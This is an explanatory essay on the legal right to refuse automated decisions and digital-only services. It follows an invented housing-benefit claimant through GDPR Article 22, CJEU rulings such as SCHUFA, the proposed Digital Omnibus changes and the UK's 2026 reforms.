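# The right to refuse automated decisions and digital-only services

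## What would it mean to refuse a digital or automated service?

Governments, banks and other large organisations now do much of their business with the public through websites and apps, and software sometimes takes decisions that staff used to take. A right to refuse would let a person insist on some other way of dealing with the organisation. The term covers two separate claims. One is to a human decision-maker, and the other is to a route that needs no device, for people who have no smartphone or internet connection or would rather not use one. The legal scholar Phuc Dao (2026), in *The Right to Remain Offline in the Digital Transformation Era*, calls the second claim a "right to remain offline" and defines it as freedom from having to use internet-based technology to exercise rights or meet everyday obligations. A single application for a welfare benefit can raise both claims.

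Ruth, an invented tenant, works part-time in a school kitchen. In March her employer cuts her hours and she can no longer cover the rent. The city's housing agency accepts claims for housing benefit only through its app. Ruth's phone is too old to run the app, so she borrows her nephew's. She photographs her tenancy agreement and latest payslips, then gets stuck on a question about household income. She asks the app's chatbot, which gives her a link to the help page she has just read. She submits the claim on a Sunday night.

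The agency's software compares her entries with payroll records, finds a mismatch and gives the claim a high score for likely error or fraud. The agency automatically refuses every claim above a set score. On Monday morning a letter appears in the app's inbox saying that the agency has refused her claim because her stated income does not match its records, and that she has a month to ask for a review. Nobody at the agency has read the claim. The payroll records still show her old hours. Ruth rings the number on the letter and gets a voice assistant, which reads the refusal back to her. She borrows the phone again, finds the review button and types three sentences about her hours. Five weeks later an officer opens the file, looks at the payslips and awards the benefit from the date of the claim.

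Ruth's agency is fictional, but real agencies use similar systems. Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, publishes a list of the decisions it makes "without human input". It automatically refuses social assistance to a customer who has not sent in bank statements, if nothing else in the case prevents automation. It also automatically cancels general housing allowance when the recipient gets a pension. Kela is much more cautious than Ruth's agency, though. It automates only where it considers the facts beyond dispute, uses fixed legal rules rather than machine learning, and includes with each automatic decision a notice that it was automatic and instructions for an appeal. Because Ruth's payslips did not match, Kela would have sent her case to a caseworker. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers a closer parallel for statistical scoring. It ran an algorithm that flagged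 housing benefit claims as high-risk, and *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, put the cost of unnecessary checks at about £4.4 million. A high score there led to a review of the claim, whereas Ruth's agency ends the claim.

The question is pressing because the automated share of decisions is due to grow quickly. In February 2026 software made only about 20% of Kela's decisions. A new information system costing almost €600 million is to raise that to roughly 80%, according to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), a copy of a plain-language Finnish news bulletin. Finnish law forbids full automation of discretionary benefits, and the bulletin gives social assistance as its example, so Kela can automatically refuse social assistance only on grounds that require no judgement, such as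 a missing document.

Norway is further along, and its welfare agency, Nav, has automated sickness benefit decisions since 2018. One Nav employee could once handle more than a hundred cases a day and now handles fewer than ten, because software has taken the easy ones. These figures come from Kalevi Sorsa -säätiö's *Tekoäly ja päätösten automatisointi eivät ole oikotie julkisen hallinnon säästöihin* (2026), a Finnish foundation's summary of a Nordic study by the think tank Demos Helsinki. ABC Nyheter's *Navs saksbehandling av sykepenger får kritikk av Riksrevisjonen* (2026) reported on 10 November that Norway's national auditor has since found errors in Nav's fully and partly automated sickness benefit cases.

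### Four things Ruth might refuse

Ruth could object to having to use a smartphone. She has no phone that runs the app, and she may not want to put her payslips on her nephew's phone. She needs an offline route, meaning a way to use the service without internet access, a smartphone, an app or an online account. This could be a paper form or a service counter.

She could object to the automated contact. She may be happy enough with the app but want to speak to a person when she has a question. Giving her that would not determine whether a person or software decides her claim. A call-centre worker, however kind, who can only read the refusal off a screen gives her human contact but cannot change the software's decision.

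She could object to the automated decision, here the score and the refusal that follows from it. Lawyers call a decision about a person "solely automated" when it has no meaningful human involvement. The word "meaningful" matters because an organisation can easily put a person somewhere in the process. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. An officer who had spent that Monday morning clicking "confirm" on a list of three hundred refusals, including Ruth's, would lack at least the time.

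Real arrangements are often harder to classify. Since 2020 the Swedish employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, has used a machine-learning system to help direct its services. Officials still formally decide which jobseekers get more personal support, but agreeing with the system is less work because, according to Kalevi Sorsa -säätiö, they must give separate reasons for departing from its recommendation.

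Or Ruth could object only to the result. She may not mind apps or software but think the agency got her income wrong. In that case she wants somebody to look again, as she would if a clerk had misread her payslips.

### Offline is a different thing from human

An organisation can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others, because the equipment a person needs, who or what answers them, and who or what makes the decision are separate features of a service. Here are five ways an agency might take the same housing claim.

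| Route | Internet or smartphone needed? | Who answers questions? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app, as in Ruth's claim | Yes | Chatbot | Software |
| Telephone line with an AI assistant | No | AI assistant | Software or staff |
| Online form that a caseworker reads | Yes | Caseworker | Caseworker |
| Paper form that a clerk types into the scoring software | No | Clerk | Software |
| Counter, with an officer who can award the benefit | No | Officer | Officer |

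The paper form is perhaps the easiest to misjudge. Ruth could hand it to a clerk, go home believing a person would decide her case, and still be refused on the same score. An online form that a caseworker reads does lead to a human decision, but people without an internet connection can't use it.

A telephone line answered by software can send callers back online. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, put an AI assistant on its national helpline. Automated self-service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls that September, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. AARP, an American membership organisation for older people, rang the line about 25 times in a small test that it calls unscientific. Asked how to estimate a benefit, the assistant recommended the agency's website, and did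 so again when the caller repeated the question. Callers can say "agent" to try to reach a member of staff.

In January 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) announced that 90% of calls to the same helpline now end in self-service or a callback. A callback may well come from a person, so this figure combines the automated and human service that a caller might want to choose between. The agency reports that technology handles 30% of calls immediately, which fits the September count.

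A person can also have several ways to reach a service and find that none of them works. AARP reports that Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, needed to change her bank details with Social Security but could not get through to a representative on the local or the national number. By her account, the callback she asked for never came. The website locked her out after it failed to recognise her middle initial, and the nearest counter was in Anchorage, a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's office eventually resolved the problem.

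This is why it helps to distinguish two policies. Digital by default means that an organisation makes the online route standard, though another may still exist. Digital-only means that people can use the service only online or through a device. Dariusz Kloza's *It's all about choice* (2021), an early academic case for a right not to use the internet, gives examples of services that had become available mainly or sometimes only online, including banking and applications for social assistance. Ruth's housing benefit is digital-only. Finland chose digital by default for official post, with a law on the primacy of electronic communication under which public authorities were to put digital messages first from 2026. Kela explained in advance that the state's electronic mailbox would switch on automatically for adults who log in to public services. It does not switch on this way for adults who never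 log in.

A default can still reach most people. Kela now sends more than 80% of its letters only electronically, and some of these ask the customer to do something, such as supply more information. Its automatic decisions include cancelling certain benefits when a customer does not answer a request for information during a periodic check. Someone who misses a message online may therefore lose a benefit through an automatic decision, without any official having looked at the case.

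### Before the decision or after it

Refusals also differ in their timing. An advance opt-out is a right to refuse automated handling before the organisation decides. Ruth would tick a box on the claim form and the software would never score her. Human review, which Ruth got, is a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision after it is made. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives an ordinary commercial example, in which a bank's website automatically turns down a loan and the customer can ring the bank to have a human reconsider.

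A human alternative is a route on which a person, not a system, handles the case from the start. An advance opt-out is of little use without one. If the agency has no officers who take new claims, Ruth's tick in the opt-out box amounts to withdrawing her application. Human review requires less work from the organisation, because the software still decides every claim and staff see only the contested ones. But the first decision stays in force during the review, which left Ruth without help with the rent for five weeks. An opt-out might not have been faster. Her claim would have joined the officers' queue at the start, and her wait would have depended on how many others opted out and how many officers the agency employed.

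### Who has to act

Most of the rules on automated decisions are in data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Its main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In Ruth's case the controller is the housing agency, even if it bought the app and the scoring software from a private supplier, as long as the supplier only follows the agency's instructions. Because this law deals with data, it has little bearing on whether people must use a device to reach a service. An agency could comply with it and still accept claims only through an app. Any duty to keep counters and paper forms comes mainly from other laws.

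The best-known data protection law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced a directive from 1995. An EU regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state, whereas a directive sets an aim and each state writes its own law to achieve it, so the details vary by country. Both open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons. A recital creates no rights by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles that follow. The difference between articles and recitals can matter a good deal to someone in Ruth's position. On automated decisions, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts Article 22 of the GDPR, which provides for human intervention and a chance to express a view and contest the decision, with recital 71, where the right to an explanation of the decision appears.

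Legislators can protect people from automated decisions in two ways. One is a right that the individual must invoke. The agency may then use software to score every claim unless the claimant objects, so Ruth has to find out that software decides, learn that she may refuse, and do so in time. Kela uses a mild form of this for some student aid, where it may automatically issue a proposed decision that becomes final unless the student requests a review.

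The other form is a prohibition that binds the organisation whether or not anyone complains. The agency then needs a legal ground before it scores the first claim, and a regulator can step in even if Ruth never learns why she was refused. The prohibition also applies to people who did not ask for it, such as a neighbour of Ruth's who would happily take an instant answer from the software, unless the law makes an exception for those who consent. The same choice arises with digital-only services. A law can entitle Ruth to a paper form on request, or it can require the agency to keep a counter open regardless of who uses it.

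A law's wording does not always show which form it takes. Article 22 gives people a "right" not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, which suggests that they must invoke it. But in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) read it as "a prohibition in principle" that the affected person does not need to invoke. The United Kingdom inherited the same article but has since relaxed it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the current British rule as permitting most such decisions by default, with safeguards that include human intervention.

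A prohibition on automated decisions binds organisations from the outset, but individuals may still have to act to get a human to review a decision. The GDPR's prohibition has an exception for decisions necessary for a contract, and an organisation that relies on it must offer human intervention to those who want it. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of an insurer, John, whose software has shaped the terms of a contract with a customer, Jane. John can comply by running a phone line that Jane can call to ask a human to reconsider.

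## What does Article 22 of the GDPR let a person refuse?

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them seriously enough, but its next three paragraphs limit much of this right. When an organisation may lawfully leave a decision to software, the person usually cannot stop it in advance and can only ask a human to review the result. An organisation that leaves a decision to software unlawfully is breaking the law whether or not the person refuses.

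### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France's data protection law of January 1978 contained an early version of the rule. It barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could consult such a profile but could not base a decision on it alone. The law also let people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them, a right that European lawyers were still debating forty years later.

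Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive brought the idea into EU law. It covered significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of traits such as creditworthiness or work performance. Some member states implemented it as a prohibition, others as a right to challenge the decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* calls the provision a dead letter. Companies complied poorly with the Directive as a whole, partly because the fines were small.

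The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept most of the old rule's structure. Regulators can now fine violators up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators also loosened the rule by adding consent as an exception. The legal scholar Bygrave argues in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* that the Directive covered only decisions that applied a personal profile, whereas Article 22 covers automated processing in general, with profiling as one example. On this reading, Article 22 covers Kela's automatic refusal of a customer who has not sent in bank statements, even though the software only detects a missing document and does not evaluate the customer's character. Some commentators think Article 22 still requires profiling.

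### What counts as a solely automated decision

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a credit-scoring case known as SCHUFA, the CJEU identified three conditions in Article 22(1). There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. If any of these is missing, no part of Article 22 applies, including the right to human intervention.

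The case depended mainly on the meaning of "decision". A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and looking at how those groups behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only sent information to lenders, who chose what to do with it.

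This argument would have left OQ with nobody to ask, because SCHUFA knew how the score was produced but said it had taken no decision, while the lender that took the decision would generally not know how the score was produced. The CJEU avoided this by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. They also noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that recital 71 extends the word to include "a measure".

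They did not say what counts as "strongly". A lender that turns down almost everyone with a low score is clearly covered, but one that turns down two-thirds of them might not be. Earlier courts had been less receptive to this kind of claim. Bygrave cites a 2014 German ruling on SCHUFA's scoring, a 2020 Dutch ruling on a digital questionnaire for gun licence applicants, and a 2020 Austrian ruling on software that estimated jobseekers' prospects. In these few cases, the courts tended to find that the system was not fully automated.

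The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of European regulators at the time, interpreted the word "solely" in guidelines revised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Draft guidance that the Dutch data protection authority published in 2025 adds that time pressure on reviewers can make a review meaningless.

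The best-known rulings on token human review came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023, in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, four drivers, three from the UK and one from Portugal, sued after Uber told them it was deactivating their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of that ruling, records that the drivers lost significant income and that Uber had no personal contact with them. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the deactivations, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court, however, found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), and did not let Uber use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. In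 October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had still not complied fully and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The other two cases concerned access to information. Drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings, and how Ola arrived at a "fraud probability score" and allocated journeys. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions too. A report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores alongside the deactivations. This is a generous reading, since few people would call a fare or a star rating a decision about them. It comes from one national appeal court, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

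The requirement of significant effects excludes trivial uses such as spam filters and, in the regulators' view, most targeted advertising. A refusal of housing benefit like Ruth's has legal effects because it settles what the state owes her. A refusal of a loan usually has no legal effects, since nobody is entitled to a loan, but recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU treated even the refusal of a mobile phone contract for €10 a month as an automated decision under Article 22.

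### The exceptions and what comes with them

An organisation may let software take such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Businesses are most likely to rely on the exception for contractual necessity, which regulators interpret narrowly. Under the 2018 guidelines, a decision is not "necessary" if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. The guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one post, who may need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with forty applicants could hardly make that argument. Cases between these two are open to dispute. The CJEU has not yet ruled on when a lender may rely on this exception, as both of its credit-scoring cases dealt with other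 questions.

A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain "suitable measures" to protect people. Article 22 does not list these measures, and its third paragraph, which guarantees human intervention, mentions only contract and consent. In SCHUFA, however, the CJEU read the safeguards in recital 71 into the exception for authorising laws. Such a law must therefore give people, including someone whose benefit claim is decided by software, at least the right to obtain human intervention, put their view and challenge the decision. It must also require the organisation to use sound statistical methods, reduce the risk of errors and prevent discrimination. The ruling goes further than Bygrave, who had earlier thought that such a law might well have to allow for review.

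OQ's case shows how hard this can be for a national law to satisfy. The only German provision that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring regulates the use of scores, not their production, and the German court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR. More than five years after OQ complained to the regulator, the CJEU left that question to the German court. If the provision was incompatible, SCHUFA would have been scoring people without any legal basis.

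When an automated decision relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) directly requires the organisation to provide at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. None of these rights guarantees a different result, since a reviewer who considers the case properly and refuses again has complied with Article 22.

The fourth paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, meaning data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation and a few similar matters. An automated decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases suitable safeguards must be in place. If Ruth's housing agency gave extra points to disabled claimants, its software could not use data about their disabilities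 merely because a general law authorised automated decisions. Recital 71 adds that such decisions should not concern a child, though the article itself does not mention children.

### A ban that looks like a right

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits the automated decisions it covers or only lets people object to them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, notes that the GDPR lists the article among the "rights of the data subject". Bygrave thought that people had to exercise the right themselves, because this reading fitted the wording, the legislative history and the rest of the regulation. The EU's parallel directive for police and criminal justice contains an express prohibition, so the legislators evidently could have written one into Article 22.

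Regulators instead read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not a person objects, in guidelines from 2018, and some academics did too. Metikoš (2023), in a note on the Amsterdam rulings, describes the article simply as a ban. The exceptions fit this reading better. If the rule applied only after a person objected, the exception for explicit consent would rarely matter, because hardly anyone would both consent to a decision and object to it.

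The CJEU settled the matter in SCHUFA by reading the article as a prohibition, though it gave little reasoning. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article, and negotiations continue.

### Why it is not an advance opt-out

A ban gives people everything an opt-out would, and more, but only where no exception applies. Where one applies, how much say the person has depends on which exception the organisation relies on.

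| Organisation's ground | Can the person refuse beforehand? | What can the person do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| No exception applies | No need, as the decision is unlawful | Complain to the regulator or go to court |
| Contractual necessity | No | Ask for a human, put their view, contest the decision |
| Authorising law | Only if that law allows it | Use the safeguards in that law, which must include human intervention |
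| Explicit consent | Yes, by withholding consent | Ask for a human, put their view, contest the decision |

Consent comes closest to an advance opt-out. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which recital 42 rules out if the person cannot refuse without detriment. A lender that relies on consent therefore needs an alternative for customers who refuse, which in practice means a member of staff who can take their applications. But the lender chooses which legal ground to rely on, and if it can show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract, the customer's preference no longer counts.

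*How I Know For Sure* (Kaushik, Yao et al., 2021) surveyed people online about solely automated decisions and their rights under the GDPR. Respondents had several misunderstandings, including the belief that they could opt out in advance. The mistake is easy to make because Article 22 begins with a right not to be subject to such decisions. Respondents also expected to have trouble knowing when software was deciding about them. An online survey cannot establish how common the belief in an advance opt-out is across Europe, but it suggests that some people will look for a tick-box to opt out that the law does not require.

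The right to object, in Article 21 of the GDPR, is closer to an opt-out than Article 22. In *SoK*, Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023) compared 25 privacy laws worldwide and classed opting out of data processing among the rights that people manage themselves. They put the right not to be subject to automated decisions in a separate group of fundamental rights and prohibitions. The GDPR contains both kinds, and they work differently.

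Article 21 covers the use of personal data, whether a person or a machine takes the decision. A person may object at any time, on grounds relating to their particular situation, if the organisation relies on a public task or its own legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Ruth could object to the fraud score because payroll records lag behind her changing hours, even if an officer took the final decision. But the agency might well persuade a court that preventing fraud is a compelling ground. She could also ask it not to use the data while it considered her objection, though this might delay her claim for longer than the score did. Article 21 does not help her against a bank that processes her data under a contract, or against an agency whose legal obligation requires the processing. The right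 to object is absolute only for direct marketing.

Neither article gives anyone an offline route. The GDPR requires organisations to make it easy for people to exercise their rights, and under recital 59 they should provide a way to make requests electronically. It does not require a counter, a paper form or a phone line. A bank may therefore comply even if it offers human intervention only through a chat window in its app, staffed by a competent employee. If Ruth's phone cannot run the app, she cannot use her right to human intervention at that bank.

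### What the organisation must explain

It is hard to contest an automated decision without knowing how the software reached it. The GDPR therefore requires organisations that take these decisions to tell people so, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". They must do this when they collect the data and again, under Article 15, when a person asks. Since only recital 71 mentions an explanation, lawyers long disputed whether this information had to cover the decision about that person or just the system in general. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that France and Hungary put an explicit right to an explanation into their national laws.

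The CJEU answered the question in a case about a €10 phone contract. A mobile operator had refused the contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found her not creditworthy. The agency then told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her showed that she had a very good credit standing. The Austrian regulator ordered the agency to explain, and in October 2019 a court found that the agency had broken the law by not doing so. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, declined to act, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing further. CK then sued the city.

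The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and a series of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result, because without one they could not use their rights under Article 22 to express their view and contest the decision. But the court said a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy that right, since most people could not understand either.

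However complex the system, the organisation must describe concisely and plainly the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. CK might have learned, for instance, that she would have passed if she had lived longer at the same address. Respondents told Kaushik and colleagues that they wanted something similar, practical information on how to get a better outcome next time. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the gap between the good standing it had reported to CK and the poor result it had apparently sent to the phone company.

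An organisation that wants to keep part of the explanation confidential as a trade secret must give that part to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides what the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not keep a rule that denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. SCHUFA had refused OQ's request on trade secrecy grounds a few years earlier.

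Organisations may not be able to produce explanations that meet this standard. State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of a loan decision made by a machine-learning system. Some ranked the factors by how much each had contributed, and others showed similar applicants who had received a different decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study was small, with nine valid questionnaires and six interviews, but if lawyers who specialise in the subject struggled, ordinary loan applicants probably would too.

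Regulators have started to enforce the duty. In autumn 2025 the Hamburg data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly answering several customers who asked why its software had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit records.

### One loan refusal, with and without a clerk

Suppose Ruth, who is waiting for her housing benefit, applies for a €1,500 loan on a bank's website. The bank buys a score for each applicant from a credit agency and refuses everyone below 600. Ruth scores 570, and the refusal appears on her nephew's phone within seconds.

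No staff member saw the application, so the decision was solely automated, and refusing online credit is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The bank therefore needs an exception. It will probably claim contractual necessity, arguing that it could not otherwise answer thousands of applicants a day. That argument is more convincing from an online-only lender than from one whose branch staff still grant small loans by hand. If the argument fails, the refusal was unlawful, whether or not Ruth complains.

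If it succeeds, the bank must still have told Ruth on the application form that software would decide and roughly how. If the software also read her bank statements and counted her trade union subscription against her, the bank needed her explicit consent for that. Ruth can now ask for an employee to reconsider the refusal. She can also contest it and explain that the agency's data miss a benefit she expects to receive. She can't insist that an employee should have handled the application from the start.

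Suppose the bank now adds a clerk, who sees each applicant's name and score with a button marked "confirm". He gets through one every twenty seconds and has never overturned a result. The letter to Ruth carries his name, and the bank's lawyers maintain that a human took the decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply. If they are right, the bank needs no exception and owes Ruth no human intervention. They are very probably wrong, because the clerk meets none of the regulators' tests and the Amsterdam court dismissed reviews that may have been more thorough than his. But it is hard for Ruth to find out how he reviewed her application, since his letter looks the same as one from somebody who spent an hour on her file. She may need a regulator to ask the bank how often its clerks disagree with the score.

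Ruth can also turn to the credit agency, whatever part the clerk played. The bank refuses everyone who scores below 600, so it draws strongly on the score, and under SCHUFA this means the agency has itself taken an automated decision. The agency needs an exception under Article 22 to do this, and must explain the score to Ruth if she asks. If the bank calculated its scores in-house, there would be no second organisation to turn to, and the question would again be whether the clerk really decided anything.

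If a conscientious clerk opens Ruth's payslips, calls her about the missing hours, and has the authority to lend to somebody with 570 points and sometimes does, then a person has made the decision and Article 22 does not apply. Ruth has had the attention that the article is meant to secure. But if the clerk misreads her payslips and refuses the loan, Article 22 gives her no right to have anybody else look again.

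## Should automated decisions be banned unless justified, or allowed with safeguards?

The EU bans solely automated decisions with serious effects unless the organisation can rely on a contract, an authorising law or the person's explicit consent. Since February 2026 the UK has allowed most such decisions without any of these, as long as the organisation offers safeguards such as human review. The two approaches often lead to the same result, because an organisation that relies on an exception under EU law owes people much the same safeguards as a British one. They differ when a company's staff could easily take the decision but the company prefers to use software, which may be illegal in the EU but is legal in the UK.

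The European Commission wants to remove most of this difference for contracts. Its data omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws published on 19 November 2025, would rewrite Article 22. National governments agreed their own version in October 2026. The European Parliament has not yet settled its position, so the current Article 22 still applies.

### What the Commission would change

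Article 22 currently opens with a person's right not to be subject to certain decisions. Under the Commission's wording, a decision with serious effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the same three exceptions applies. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft that marks up the Commission's text, includes this wording.

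Rewording a ban with three exceptions as a permission limited to three situations does not change which decisions software may make. Dropping the word "right" could still matter in close cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and a company could argue that the conditions of a permission need not be read as strictly.

The bigger change is a clause in the contract exception that would let a company rely on contractual necessity "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by software alone. At present, regulators can argue that a decision by a member of staff would be less intrusive, so an employer with forty applicants would struggle to justify automatic rejections. The new clause would let that employer reject applicants automatically.

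The word "necessary" would remain, but it would exclude very little if only the decision, and not its automation, had to be necessary. A lender can't lend without deciding whether to, and an employer can't hire without choosing someone, so almost any decision about whether to offer someone a contract would qualify.

The clause would hardly affect public agencies. Ruth's claim for housing benefit is not a contract, so her agency would still need a law that authorises its automatic refusals. The safeguards would stay, because the Commission would replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The Commission would also excuse some small businesses from giving customers a privacy notice, but not those that make automated decisions.

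Another part of the omnibus could make these decisions harder to contest. People obtain an explanation by making an access request under Article 15, and the Commission's proposal would let organisations refuse or charge for a request from someone who abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An insurer might try to use this rule against a customer who wants an explanation to dispute being turned down, even though the CJEU has held that people need explanations for that purpose. The Council's drafts replace this wording with a test of abusive intention.

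### The Council restores the right but keeps the clarification

In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the whole omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, both bodies and national governments opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. The definition matters for automated decisions because the GDPR applies only to personal data. Under the narrower version, a company that scored people from records it could not itself link to names might have escaped Article 22.

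Cyprus, which chaired negotiations between national governments in the Council of the EU in early 2026, used the joint opinion to prepare its second compromise text. In an April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Cyprus explained that several governments had demanded changes to the Commission's version of Article 22. The compromise therefore kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", and people would still have a right not to be subject to these decisions.

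The Council kept the Commission's point about contracts in recital 38, under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also take it. The Council thus restored the wording of the right but kept most of the practical change.

A recital can't override an article, so courts would have more freedom to depart from a clarification made only in a recital than from one in Article 22 itself. They might still follow it, because "necessary" is vague enough for a recital to shape its meaning, and the CJEU gave recital 71 considerable weight in SCHUFA. A regulator that wanted to keep the 2018 test would have to explain why it was disregarding a recital written to replace that test.

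Recital 38 does add one limit. When several automated systems would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. An insurer might have to choose software that needs ten facts about a customer over software that needs two hundred. But the comparison covers only automated systems, so it leaves out the option of having an employee assess the application.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, may have celebrated too early. In March 2026, it published two responses to the Council's first compromise. *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure, and *The Digital Omnibus* described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present". But the later drafts, from April to June, contain the clarification in recital 38, which weakens the protection in contract cases almost as much as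 the Commission's clause would.

The Cypriot presidency seems to have regarded the clarification as minor. When some governments complained in June that the compromise did not simplify enough, Cyprus answered with a long list of the compromise's GDPR simplifications in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The list included the removal of a duty to send regulators the contact details of data protection officers, but not Article 22.

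Agreement took another four months. Germany and seven other governments asked for more time in late June, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech technology association AAVIT. Ambassadors examined a new version on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the last round of changes strengthened the protection of trade secrets and required the Commission to report on the burden on small companies. Neither change concerns automated decisions, so Article 22 in the agreed text probably reads much as it did in the June draft.

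Negotiations on the final law can't begin until Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The data omnibus will therefore miss the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders had requested for every pending omnibus, and which the separate AI omnibus met. A joint draft report from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But Parliament could still move towards the Commission's position. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and Rijo notes that the privacy group noyb classed 248 from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy.

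### The British reversal

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. EU regulators set out a similar test in guidelines, but the UK has now put its test in legislation.

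Article 22B keeps the old restriction for sensitive data. A company may automate a significant decision that uses these data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new British legal ground that lets organisations use data for listed purposes, such as detecting crime, without weighing their interests against the person's.

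For all other data, an organisation needs no special exception. It still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data and must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. These require it to give people information about the decisions it has taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If Ruth's agency were British, data protection rules would not require a law authorising its automation, though other law might still restrict it.

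Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that settle whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. Regulations could therefore decide either way on a clerk who presses "confirm" every twenty seconds. Guidance on the old rule from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, treated a token check as no human involvement. Such guidance influences courts but, unlike regulations, does not bind them.

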